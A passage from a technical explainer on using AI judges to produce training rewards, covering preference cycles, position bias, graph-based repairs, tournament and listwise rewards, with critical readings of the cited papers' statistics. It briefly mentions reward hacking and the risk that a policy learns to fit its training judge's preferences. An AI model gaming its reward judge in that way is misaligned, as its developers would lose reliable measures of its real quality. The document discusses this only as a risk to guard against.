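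These annotators were also human, and automated judges don't show the same pattern. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's best RewardBench accuracy was 90.5% when it named the better answer and 88.0% when it scored each one alone. Llama-3.1-8B did better when scoring (79.3%) than when naming the better answer (74.2%). Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers at once.

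Asking an automated judge how much better the winner is may also do harm. When Llama chose among five degrees of preference instead of two, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 70.0%, and two options worked best overall. A developer who wants to measure strength of preference with a judge like this one may do better to ask for a plain choice and use the probability the judge assigned to it, if confidence is an acceptable substitute for how much the difference matters.

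## When pairwise choices contradict each other

A judge can also make choices that no set of scores could produce. Suppose it compares three answers two at a time and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward r that matched all three choices would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because r(A) can't be greater than itself. The hidden scores of the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the cycle either.

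A common reward in GRPO is an answer's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each answer wins one comparison and loses one. All three therefore get a reward of 0.5 and an advantage of zero, as if the judge had called them equal.

DPO can't satisfy a cycle of preferences either. Each margin h is the difference between the implicit rewards of two responses, so the three margins around the cycle always add up to zero and can't all be positive. The total loss is lowest when all three are zero, as they are at the start of training. If the pairs arrive in separate batches, each update partly undoes the others.

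### How often judges produce cycles

Researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured such cycles and built a method to remove them. The first version of their paper, *Taming the Judge* (October 2025), called the measure Conflict Detection Rate and the method Deconflicted Graph Rewards (DGR). The revised version, *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), calls them Cycle Incidence Rate and Topological Consensus Rewards. The results below come from the revised version.

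The conflict rate is the share of prompts for which a judge's pairwise choices form a cycle, such as preferring answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and a tie cannot form part of a cycle. With four answers per prompt from the benchmark RewardBench 2, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

A low conflict rate isn't necessarily good, because a judge that called every pair a tie would have a rate of zero. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the rate was 6.7% under one prompt and 2.3% under another that told the judge to call a tie when in doubt. The second prompt also lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 76.8%.

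Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random errors, but random errors can explain only a small part of this judge's errors. An accuracy of 85.7% means an error rate of 14.3%. If the judge made independent errors at that rate on every pair, about a third of all groups of four would contain a cycle. A cycle rate of 6.7% would require independent errors on only about 2.3% of pairs. These estimates are rough because the accuracy figure covers only comparisons with the known best answer and leaves out ties. Most of the judge's errors must therefore fit a consistent ranking, as they would if the judge always favored longer answers, and removing cycles doesn't correct errors of that kind.

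### Deconflicted Graph Rewards, step by step

A judge comparing the four answers from before, with hidden qualities of 9, 8, 3 and 2, might get five of the six pairs right but prefer D, the worst answer, to A, the best.

DGR first builds a graph with an arrow from each winning answer to the answer it beat. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The graph contains two cycles of three answers, and both include the arrow from D to A.

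It then looks for the largest set of choices that a single ranking can satisfy. Finding this set exactly is hard for large graphs, so it uses a greedy procedure from 1993. Answers with no losses go to the front of the ranking, and answers with no wins go to the back. If no answer fits either case, the one with the most wins minus losses goes next. The method deletes every choice that contradicts the finished ranking. In the example, A and B tie at +1. If A goes first, B, C and D follow in order, and the method deletes only the choice of D over A. If B goes first, the method deletes the correct choice of A over B and must then delete another.

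Finally, each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the choices that remain, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual.

| Answer | Wins minus losses, all choices | Advantage | Wins minus losses, D over A deleted | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | +1.00 | +2 | +1.26 |
| B | +1 | +1.00 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C | −1 | −1.00 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | −1 | −1.00 | −2 | −1.26 |

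Here the repair works well. It separates A from B and C from D, which the plain win rate leaves tied.

But this example is the most favorable one. A judge could make six single mistakes on four answers. Three of them reverse neighbors in the true ranking, such as A and B, and produce a slightly wrong ranking with no cycle. These mistakes are probably the most common, since neighbors tend to be closest in quality. Two others reverse answers two places apart and produce a cycle of three. Every choice in that cycle looks equally suspicious, so the method has to delete one arbitrarily. Only the reversal of the best and worst answers can be identified from the graph alone.

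Arbitrarily deleting a choice to break a cycle also removes the evidence that the judge was inconsistent. In the three-answer cycle at the start of this section, deleting the choice of C over A leaves rewards of +1, 0 and −1, and advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. A judge that had ranked the three answers consistently would have produced the same advantages. The win rate's three zeros seem to summarize that cycle more accurately.

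Larger groups of answers contain more evidence about which choice is wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated groups of 8 to 12 answers with independent errors at rates of 10–30%. On average, 85.2% of the choices their method deleted were errors, compared with 20.1% for random deletion. The share rose from 76.3% with 8 answers to 91.6% with 12. They advise using at least 8 answers for the theory to hold well, but their training experiments on group size covered 4 to 7.

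### What the repair did for training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,000 user prompts, using Qwen3-32B as the judge. They compared DGR with four other ways of getting rewards from the same judge and ran each method five times. GPT-4.1 evaluated the results on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluated them on WritingBench.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | WritingBench |
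| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 49.1 | 7.31 | 7.95 |
| Score from 1 to 10 for each answer | 48.4 | 7.93 | 8.12 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.4 | 7.33 | 8.24 |
| Win rate | 51.6 | 7.58 | 8.44 |
| Elo ratings from the same choices | 52.0 | 7.87 | 8.32 |
| DGR | 52.9 | 8.06 | 8.56 |

Comparing DGR with the win rate isolates the effect of the repair, because both use the same kind of choices but the win rate leaves the cycles in. On Arena-Hard, DGR scores 1.3 points higher, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point across runs. With five runs per method, the t-statistic is about 2.0, below the roughly 2.3 needed for significance at the 5% level. In a second set of runs, with Qwen3-8B and a related algorithm called GSPO, DGR led by 0.6 points on Arena-Hard, but the win rate scored very slightly higher on WritingBench.

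Another baseline casts more doubt on the size of the effect. HodgeRank fits scores to the choices by least squares and deletes nothing. When the judge has compared every pair, HodgeRank scores each answer as its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of answers. If there are no ties, GRPO therefore computes the same advantages from HodgeRank as from the win rate, yet HodgeRank reached 52.5 and the win rate 51.6. About 8% of this judge's comparisons were ties in the benchmark test, and different handling of ties may explain some of this 0.9-point gap, but run-to-run variation probably explains much of it. DGR's lead over HodgeRank is smaller than that gap, at 0.4 points.

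Deleting random choices until no cycles remained gave 51.6, the same as no repair. Reversing random choices gave 51.0. Liu and colleagues read this as confirmation that cycles come from uncertainty rather than firmly held but mistaken preferences. The 0.6-point drop is weak support for this interpretation because the standard deviation is 1 point.

The repair is cheap, at least. It takes under a millisecond per group, while the judge's comparisons take seconds.

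### Choices that flip when the answers swap places

A judge can contradict itself on a single pair of answers by choosing A when A comes first in the prompt and B when B does. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this for 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if swapping the order changed the verdict on which answer was better, even if one of the two verdicts was a tie.

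The judges compared pairs of answers from two sets. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote one answer each. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to a GRPO group. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was inconsistent on 7.2% of the easy pairs and 25.0% of the hard ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 22.1% and 57.3%.

These contradictions and the cycles are related, but one can exist without the other. A judge that always picks the first answer it reads produces a cycle if it sees A and B, then B and C, then C and A. If the last comparison shows A before C instead, the same judge produces the consistent ranking A, B, C. A judge that ignores the content of the answers can therefore have a conflict rate of zero, and only swapping the order would reveal the problem.

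Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on each question would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.08 changes. An inconsistent pair needs at least one change whatever the ranking, and these pairs account for 3.75 of the 4.08. For GPT-5-Chat, they account for 6.54 of 6.70. Very little contradiction remains beyond the inconsistent pairs, which suggests that developers should check for these pairs before they look for cycles.

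A common remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when its verdicts differ. This can create new contradictions, because A may tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counted both these and ordinary cycles, and found at least one contradiction in 11.7% of groups of four answers judged by GPT-4o and 32.4% of those judged by the small Llama-3.2-3B. It traced most of the contradictions to ties. Averaging the two orders before picking an outcome, as Guo and colleagues did, lowered the figures to 2.8% and 8.1%.

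Contradictions that involve ties are less serious than cycles. If three answers have qualities of 8.0, 7.6 and 7.2, and the judge can't detect differences smaller than 0.5, it will call both neighboring pairs ties and still prefer the first answer to the last. A scalar reward fits all three verdicts.

### Scores that disagree with the judge's own choices

The same judge may also give answer X a 4 and answer Y a 3, then choose Y when comparing them directly. GRPO on the scores would reinforce X over Y, while DPO on the choice would favor Y. The policy's learned preference would depend on whether the developer asked the judge for scores or a choice.

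Wang and colleagues found that scores out of 5 did not match choices in 23.3% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for Llama-3.2-3B. In Feng and colleagues' tests, scores and choices agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs for GPT-5-Chat, the best of the judges, but on only 41.5% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices were the most consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, but they matched its scores on only 32.5% of the hard pairs.

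Some of these mismatches are not reversals, because Wang and colleagues also count cases where the judge gives two answers the same score and then picks one of them. Equal scores are common on a five-point scale. To test the effect of the coarse scale, they asked for scores out of 100 and used the judge's mean score instead of the mode. Mismatches fell to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6% for GPT-4o, so the coarse scale explains about a third of the mismatches for Llama and a fifth for GPT-4o. Some of the rest are probably cases where the judge calls a pair equal but the finer scores differ slightly.

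They also used the finer scores to select DPO training pairs for two small models, then evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for answer length. The win rate rose from 19.1% to 20.5% for a Llama model and from 16.8% to 18.5% for a Qwen model. These gains are small, and the table gives no spread across runs.

*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng et al., 2026) trains the judge itself to be consistent. After supervised training and a round of DPO against biases such as position and length, it uses GRPO to reward the judge more when its scores agree with its choices between the same answers. On the paper's own benchmark, the finished judge's scores and choices agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the base model and 46.0–54.2% for seven others. They still conflicted about a third of the time, even though the benchmark came from the same data pipeline as the training set.

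Agreement between the two formats is also easy to achieve on its own, since a judge that calls everything equal in both never contradicts itself. This judge did not become consistent that way, as its agreement with human annotators on a separate test set rose from 69.6% to 76.8% over the whole training procedure. Without the GRPO stage, it reached only 74.5%.

### Treating the cycle as real

So far, every remedy has assumed that the contradictions are mistakes. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes no such assumption. It trains a preference model that reads two answers and outputs the probability that the first one wins, with no scores behind it. The aim is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. Such a policy always exists if it may choose its answers at random, even when the preferences form a cycle. (In practice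 the method also penalizes drift from a reference model.)

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The average win rates are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B, so a win-rate reward pushes the policy toward A. But a policy that always writes A loses 60% of its comparisons with one that always writes C. The Nash policy writes C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each, and it wins half of its comparisons with any of the three.

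A judge's pairwise choices can form a cycle without any error. Suppose a judge weighs accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three. If the answers rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity, the judge will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same cycle appears when three people each hold one of these rankings and vote on each pair. Liu and colleagues accept that real preferences can form cycles when answers excel in different ways, and that their method would then delete valid choices.

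The danger of Nash learning is that it also treats noise in the judge's choices as real preference. In the earlier example, the judge's only mistake was to prefer D to A. If we treat the six choices as certain, the unbeaten policy writes A, B and D a third of the time each. D is the worst answer, and it gets this share only because of that one mistake. A preference model trained on many comparisons would smooth out an isolated mistake, but not a recurring bias.

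Repeating the comparisons many times can distinguish noise from a true cycle, because at least one choice in a random cycle should weaken or reverse. Feng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ran a small judge, Qwen3-4B, ten times and found that its overall rate of inconsistent pairs had a variance of only 2.2 millionths. If each of the 9,750 pairs had the same independent chance of flipping on every run, the variance would be 11 to 24 millionths, depending on whether they used the easy or the hard set. This judge apparently flips on largely the same pairs each time, which would mean that much of its inconsistency isn't random.

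A contradiction that recurs could still come from position bias, so the repeated comparisons need to show each pair in both orders. A true cycle should persist even if we swap the order, reword the prompt, or switch to a judge from another model family.

When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. They conclude that judges shift their criteria from pair to pair. However, a fixed rubric with several criteria can still produce a true cycle, so asking the judge about one criterion at a time is a sharper test. If the cycle comes from combining accuracy, clarity and brevity, the judge should rank the responses consistently on each criterion, and combining the three rankings should reproduce the cycle. If judgments on a single criterion also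 form cycles, noise or shifting criteria are more likely causes. Liu and colleagues propose looking for agreement among several judges and for cycles that recur across prompts, but leave both to future work.

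## Turning many choices into rewards with tournaments

GRPO needs one number per answer, so a judge's choices must first be converted into scores. One way is to have the judge compare every pair of answers and use each answer's win rate, the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, as its reward. A group of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 8 needs 28 calls to the judge and a group of 16 needs 120. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls.

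Comparing every other answer with a single pivot answer takes fewer judge calls, 7 for a group of 8. If the judge returns only winner labels, the other seven answers are separated only into those that beat the pivot and those that lost to it. When the pivot is the best of the eight, the others all lose to it and tie with one another. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, describe BRPO, which samples its pivot from the group, and note that the resulting loss in performance has not been explicitly measured.

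A knockout also takes 7 calls, because each match eliminates one answer. An answer's reward is the number of matches it wins. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on repeated knockouts and compares them with win rates and scores.

### Eight answers in a knockout

The policy writes eight answers to a prompt. A program shuffles them and splits them into equal heats. For each heat, the judge reads the prompt, a rubric and the answers, then names a fixed number of winners. Each winner earns a point and goes on to the next round, where the program shuffles again. The tournament ends when few enough answers remain. The program can then repeat the tournament with all eight answers and add up each answer's points.

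Yang and colleagues tried two designs. In the first, each heat has two answers and one winner, so the rounds take 4, 2 and 1 calls, or 7 in total. In the second, each heat has four answers and two winners. The first round takes 2 calls and the second takes 1, so the tournament stops after 3 calls with two answers left.

Suppose the answers run from A, the best, to H, the worst, and the judge makes no mistakes. The first shuffle leaves them in alphabetical order, so the heats of two are A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H, and the heats of four are A, B, C, D and E, F, G, H. In the second round of the heats of two, A meets E and C meets G. The table shows the points from this draw and the average over all possible draws.

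| Answer | Wins over all pairs | Heats of two, this draw | Heats of four, this draw | Heats of two, average | Heats of four, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

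One repeat always leaves ties. With heats of two, the two losing semifinalists tie at 1 point and the four first-round losers tie at 0. In this draw, B lost to A in the first round, so it ties with H and finishes below G. With heats of four, answers tie at 2 points, at 1 point and at 0, so no answer has a score of its own.

More repeats average out the randomness of the draw, but the resulting scores still differ from the win rates that a full set of comparisons would give. With heats of two, the average points fall steeply from A to B and then flatten. After GRPO's normalization, A's advantage is +2.32, compared with +1.53 under the win rate, and B's is +0.61 instead of +1.09. D's advantage is negative, whereas it is slightly positive under the win rate. With heats of four and a perfect judge, A and B both survive every round, so no number of repeats can separate them.

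A real judge also makes mistakes, and in a knockout one mistake is enough to eliminate an answer. If the judge picks the wrong answer in 15% of matches, independently, A wins all three of its matches only 61% of the time and gets no points 15% of the time. Under the win rate, with the same judge, A would lose about one comparison in seven.

Yang and colleagues include one group's log, which shows how unstable the outcome can be. The group played two repeats with heats of two. The winner of a repeat earns 3 points in it, and the highest total across both repeats was also 3, so each repeat's winner must have lost its first match in the other. The judge ran at temperature zero, which removes most of its randomness, so the difference presumably came from the pairings and the order of the answers in the prompt.

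The last step rescales the points so that the lowest total in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An answer in the required format gets an additional 1. GRPO would normalize the points anyway, so the rescaling only affects how much they count relative to format. For example, a tournament winner in the wrong format gets a reward of 1, the same as the last-placed answer in the right format.

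### Results on research reports

Yang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy could search the web and open pages before writing a long answer to a research question. GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each question, and every method used the same rubrics. The researchers tested the policies on Deep Research Bench, a set of open-ended research tasks.

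| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One score per answer | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| One score per rubric criterion | 40–56 | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| One score per rubric criterion, with GDPO | 40–56 | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best tournament | 21, then 24 | 52.28 | 55.09 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training questions. The untrained policy scored 32.13. The best tournament after one epoch was heats of two with three repeats, and after two epochs it was heats of four with eight.)

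Single scores did worst. By the end of the second epoch, the policy trained on them had fallen back to its starting performance. Scores can still be useful, though. With GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each of several rewards separately, criterion scores did as well after two epochs as the win rate over all pairs. Changing how the algorithm combined the scores raised the result by 9.5 points without any comparisons between answers.

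The number of judge calls is only a rough guide to training time. The first epoch averaged 11.48 hours with the scoring methods and took 59.65 hours with one knockout (7 calls), 67.77 with three knockouts (21 calls), and 88.59 with all pairs. Each extra knockout added only 3 to 5 hours, so the number of calls doesn't explain most of the gap between scoring and tournaments. Having to run rounds one after another may contribute, as may differences in the length of the policies' answers.

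### The best of ten settings

The tournament figures above are the best from ten settings, which combine two tournament designs with five different numbers of repeats. The full results are much less orderly.

| Repeats | Heats of two, one epoch | Heats of two, two epochs | Heats of four, one epoch | Heats of four, two epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
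| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

Scores go up and down as the number of repeats increases, whereas they should rise and then level off if repeats simply made the reward less noisy. Heats of two with three repeats were the best of all ten settings after one epoch and the second worst after two epochs. Heats of four with eight repeats went from worst to best between the same two points.

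Yang and colleagues attribute this to the stage of training. They suggest that the answers differ widely early on, when a sharp choice between two is most useful, and become closer later, when a larger heat with two winners gives a gentler signal. That may be right, but each setting had only one training run, and ordinary variation between runs would produce the same kind of table.

Averaged over the ten settings, tournaments scored 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, about one point more than all pairs each time. The scores after two epochs have a standard deviation of 3.1. If the ten settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of them would still be expected to land nearly 5 points above their average, and the actual winner is 3.3 above it. The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline is therefore hard to take at face value. (It is also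 measured against all pairs. GDPO was slightly stronger, which makes the gain 4.38.)

Comparing heats of two with four repeats to all pairs in one order is fairer because both use 28 calls. The heats scored 46.33 after one epoch and 55.04 after two, while all pairs scored 46.25 and 50.57. With only one run of each, the larger gap after the second epoch could be a real advantage or luck.

### Other judges and another benchmark

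In both of these tables, the same judge model supplied the rewards and the final scores, so a policy could have scored higher by learning that judge's preferences. To check this, Yang and colleagues rescored the first-epoch policies with a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The all-pairs policy scored 35.50, and the four tournament policies (heats of four, one to four repeats) scored between 38.64 and 43.06. Even the three-repeat policy, which had trailed all pairs under the original judge, now scored higher.

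This is the best evidence in the paper that knockouts can beat the win rate, and it suggests that the gain is unlikely to come simply from fitting the training judge. However, both judges are Qwen models and may share some biases. The researchers repeated the scoring three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.10, which shows that the second judge's scores are consistent, but not that a second training run would produce the same policy.

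The new judge also changed the ranking of the scoring methods. The policy trained with GRPO on criterion scores had beaten the one trained on single scores by about 4 points, but it lost by 6 under the new judge.

In further runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B supplied the rewards as well as the evaluation. After two epochs, the tournament policies scored 49.28 to 55.75, against 47.65 for criterion scores. In runs with the original judge and a smaller policy of 3 billion parameters, tournaments scored 45.88 to 48.94, against 41.67 for criterion scores. Neither set of runs included all pairs or GDPO, the two strongest alternatives. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, all pairs scored 51.69. Heats of two scored 51.05 to 52.54 across four settings, three of which were below all pairs.

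No scoring method under plain GRPO performed as well as a typical tournament, but the tournament's lead over comparing all pairs is small and may not exist outside research reports.

### Seeding the draw

A random draw can eliminate the second-best answer in the first round. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by seeding the answers, as sports tournaments do with players. The policy first writes one answer, the pivot, by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares the pivot with each of the other answers, and the resulting scores determine the seeds. In the first round, the top seed meets the bottom seed, the second seed meets the second from bottom, and so on.

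For eight answers, seeding and knockout take seven comparisons each. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scores both answers in a pair and reads every pair in both orders, so the 14 comparisons require 28 calls. The tournament then converts the finishing order into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0. Scores from earlier matches break ties between answers eliminated in the same round.

Zhang and colleagues used several tournament formats to train an 8-billion-parameter policy to plan trips. They measured how often its plans beat a fixed set of plans from strong commercial models.

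| Format | Comparisons for eight answers | Win rate against the fixed plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised training only | none | 16.4% |
| Pivot | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

(A Swiss system eliminates nobody and pairs answers with equal records. In double elimination, an answer goes out after its second defeat.)

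Every format clearly improved on supervised training. The differences among the better formats are less certain, because with 250 test prompts each figure has a sampling error of roughly 3 points. The results fit the claim that a seeded knockout performs almost as well as comparing all pairs, but they can't establish that seeding beats double elimination.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that comparisons solve a problem with scores. As the policy improves, its answers all receive similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In their example, the judge's random error was about as large as the spread between answers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies the error along with the real differences. When the two have equal variance, half of the variance in the advantages is noise.

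Ranking alone doesn't remove this noise, because even nearly identical answers are spread across the full range of rewards. A tournament helps only if the judge picks the better answer more reliably when it sees two side by side than when it sees them one at a time.

With groups of 16, the seeded knockout reached a win rate of 41.8%, while GRPO on separate scores stayed at 16.4%. Part of that gap may come from the judges' inputs rather than their output format, because the scoring judge received only the final answer, while the comparing judge also received the policy's reasoning and its calls to search and map tools.

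### Comparisons in larger training runs

Developers of large models also use comparisons for tasks without a checkable answer. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team describes how its model of about a trillion parameters judges its own answers. A copy of the model acts as a critic, comparing the policy's answers in pairs against several rubrics and ranking them. One set of rubrics is designed to prevent reward hacking. The critic keeps learning during the run from tasks with verifiable results, which is meant to keep its more subjective judgments up to date as the policy changes.

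Kimi K2's training objective differs from GRPO in a way that matters for rankings. For each answer, it minimizes

( r − m − τ log( π / π_old ) )²

where r is the reward, m is the group's mean reward, π and π_old are the answer's probabilities under the new and the previous policy, and τ is a constant. The minimum lies where the log-probability has changed by (r − m) / τ. Nothing divides by the standard deviation, so, unlike in GRPO, doubling the distance between ranks doubles the change that the objective asks for.

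NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models use a separate judge. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning, on human preferences and synthetic safety data. It cites earlier findings that such judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry reward models and lower the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) puts preference training last of three reinforcement learning stages, after verifiable-reward tasks and software engineering.

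*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which adopts the Nano model's preference data and much of its recipe, gives more detail on the comparisons. The judge reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. It compares every pair of answers to a prompt, which the developers justify by the quality of the signal. NVIDIA evidently considers this practical, at least in this stage, even though the number of comparisons grows quadratically with the number of answers. The developers also adjust the rewards for length and give a bonus to concise answers of sufficient quality.

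Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), a group from Meta and elsewhere, use a similar method for mathematics and physics in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They first train a judge on tasks with verifiable rewards, then train the policy on the judge's comparisons of several answers at once. They report better results than with scalar reward models or rule-based checkers, both on problems with definite answers and on instruction following. A judge trained on the policy's own answers also did better than one trained on other answers, and better than the larger GPT-OSS-120B, which was only prompted to judge. The scalar reward models don't reason before they score, so we can't tell whether the gain over them came from the comparisons or the reasoning.

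Comparisons can also be used to train the judge before the policy's training begins. Song and colleagues train a judge that scores one answer at a time, using only pairs in which people chose the better answer. The judge samples several scores for each answer in a pair, and each score is rewarded according to how well it separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. Once trained, the judge needs eight calls to score a group of eight answers. In their tests, this judge produced better policies than pairwise judges did, with much less compute, so single scores may have performed poorly in Tournament-GRPO because the judge had not been trained to score.

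### A reward curve that cannot show progress

Developers usually watch the average reward to see whether training is still improving the policy, but an average win rate can't show this. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, so if there are no ties, the group's mean stays at 0.5 throughout training, regardless of how good the answers are.

A single knockout with heats of two has the same property. It distributes 7 points among eight answers, and the mean after rescaling is always 0.29. With more repeats, the mean depends on how much the tournaments agree, not on the quality of the answers. Two repeats distribute 14 points. If the same answer wins both and some answer gets nothing, the rescaled mean is again 0.29. In the logged group where each winner lost its first match in the other repeat, the mean was twice as high, at 0.58. As a policy's answers become more alike, the tournaments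 could disagree more, and the reward curve could rise without any answer getting better.

Yang and colleagues therefore used the reward curve only to check that the computation was working, and judged progress on the benchmark. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, say the typical risk of pairwise rewards is that they depend on the pair. The same text can earn a reward of 1 in a weak group and 0 in a strong one.

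The policy's win rate against a fixed set of answers, such as answers saved from before training, can rise as the policy improves. The fixed plans in ArenaRL's benchmark serve this purpose. ArenaRL's pivot is unsuitable because the current policy writes a new one each time, so the pivot improves along with the answers compared with it. Even a fixed set stops being informative once the policy beats it almost every time.

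Absolute scores have a similar limit. Li and colleagues found that a fixed scorer's ratings bunched into a narrower range later in training. So when the scores level off, the policy may have stopped improving, or the scorer may just be unable to distinguish between the policy's answers any longer.

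## Training on a full ranking

A tournament approximates a ranking from many small comparisons. A judge can also rank all the answers to a prompt at once. GRPO needs each place in the ranking converted to a number, but DPO can train directly on the order through the Plackett-Luce model.

### The probability of an order

The Plackett-Luce model fills a ranking one place at a time. Each answer still available takes the next place with a probability proportional to exp(s), where s is its hidden score. If the K answers, from first place to last, have scores s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_K, the ranking has probability

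P = exp(s₁) / ( exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K) ) × exp(s₂) / ( exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_K) ) × …

and so on until one answer remains.

Suppose answers 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Answer 1 takes first place with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. Answer 2 then takes second place with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73, which leaves answer 3 in third. The order 1-2-3 therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The order 2-1-3 has probability 0.22, 1-3-2 has 0.18, and 3-2-1 has 0.02.

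The formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model when there are two answers. When there are more, a winner label supplies only the first factor, while a full ranking supplies all of them.

Training minimizes −log P. To train a policy without a reward model, we replace each score with β log( π / π₀ ), as in DPO. The constant Z cancels again because it multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction. Rafailov and colleagues gave this version in the DPO paper but ran no experiments with it.

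### Three losses for one ranking

The name "listwise preference optimization" comes from *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), though an earlier method, PRO, had already trained on rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss. *LiPO* treated training on rankings as a long-standing search engine problem, sorting a list of documents for a query, and compared the loss functions that search researchers had developed for it.

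One option is to split the ranking into pairs and apply the DPO loss to each. With four answers ranked from best to worst, the first update pushes them by +1.5β, +0.5β, −0.5β and −1.5β, respectively.

Fitting Plackett-Luce to the same ranking gives pushes of +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08. It pushes the worst answer down harder than it pushes the best one up, because the worst answer loses every successive choice and each loss counts for more as fewer answers remain.

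LiPO's own method, the lambda loss, also splits the ranking into pairs but weights each pair by its effect on a ranking metric. The metric is discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, the sum over all answers of

( 2^ψ − 1 ) / log( 1 + τ )

Here ψ is the answer's quality label, between 0 and 1, and τ is its position in the list when sorted by the policy's own scores. A good answer adds more to DCG when it is near the top of the list. A pair's weight is how much DCG would change if the two answers swapped positions.

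The table shows these weights for the four answers from earlier, with their hidden qualities of 9, 8, 3 and 2 rescaled to labels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. (The logarithm is base 2. Another base would rescale all the weights equally.)

| Pair | Weight if the policy's order is A, B, C, D | Weight if the policy's order is D, A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 0.046 | 0.016 |
| A over C | 0.317 | 0.127 |
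| A over D | 0.408 | 0.265 |
| B over C | 0.067 | 0.035 |
| B over D | 0.119 | 0.296 |
| C over D | 0.006 | 0.047 |

When the policy's order is right, the lambda loss gives almost no weight to the pair of C and D, which are close in quality and at the bottom of the list. If the policy wrongly puts D first, the three pairs that include D account for 77% of the total weight, up from 55%.

These weights depend on label values, which a ranking alone doesn't supply. The other two losses don't use label values, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, they treat a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. When only a ranking is available, LiPO derives labels from each answer's rank. Four answers get 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, so the lambda loss then also treats neighboring answers as equally far apart.

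### What LiPO's experiments found

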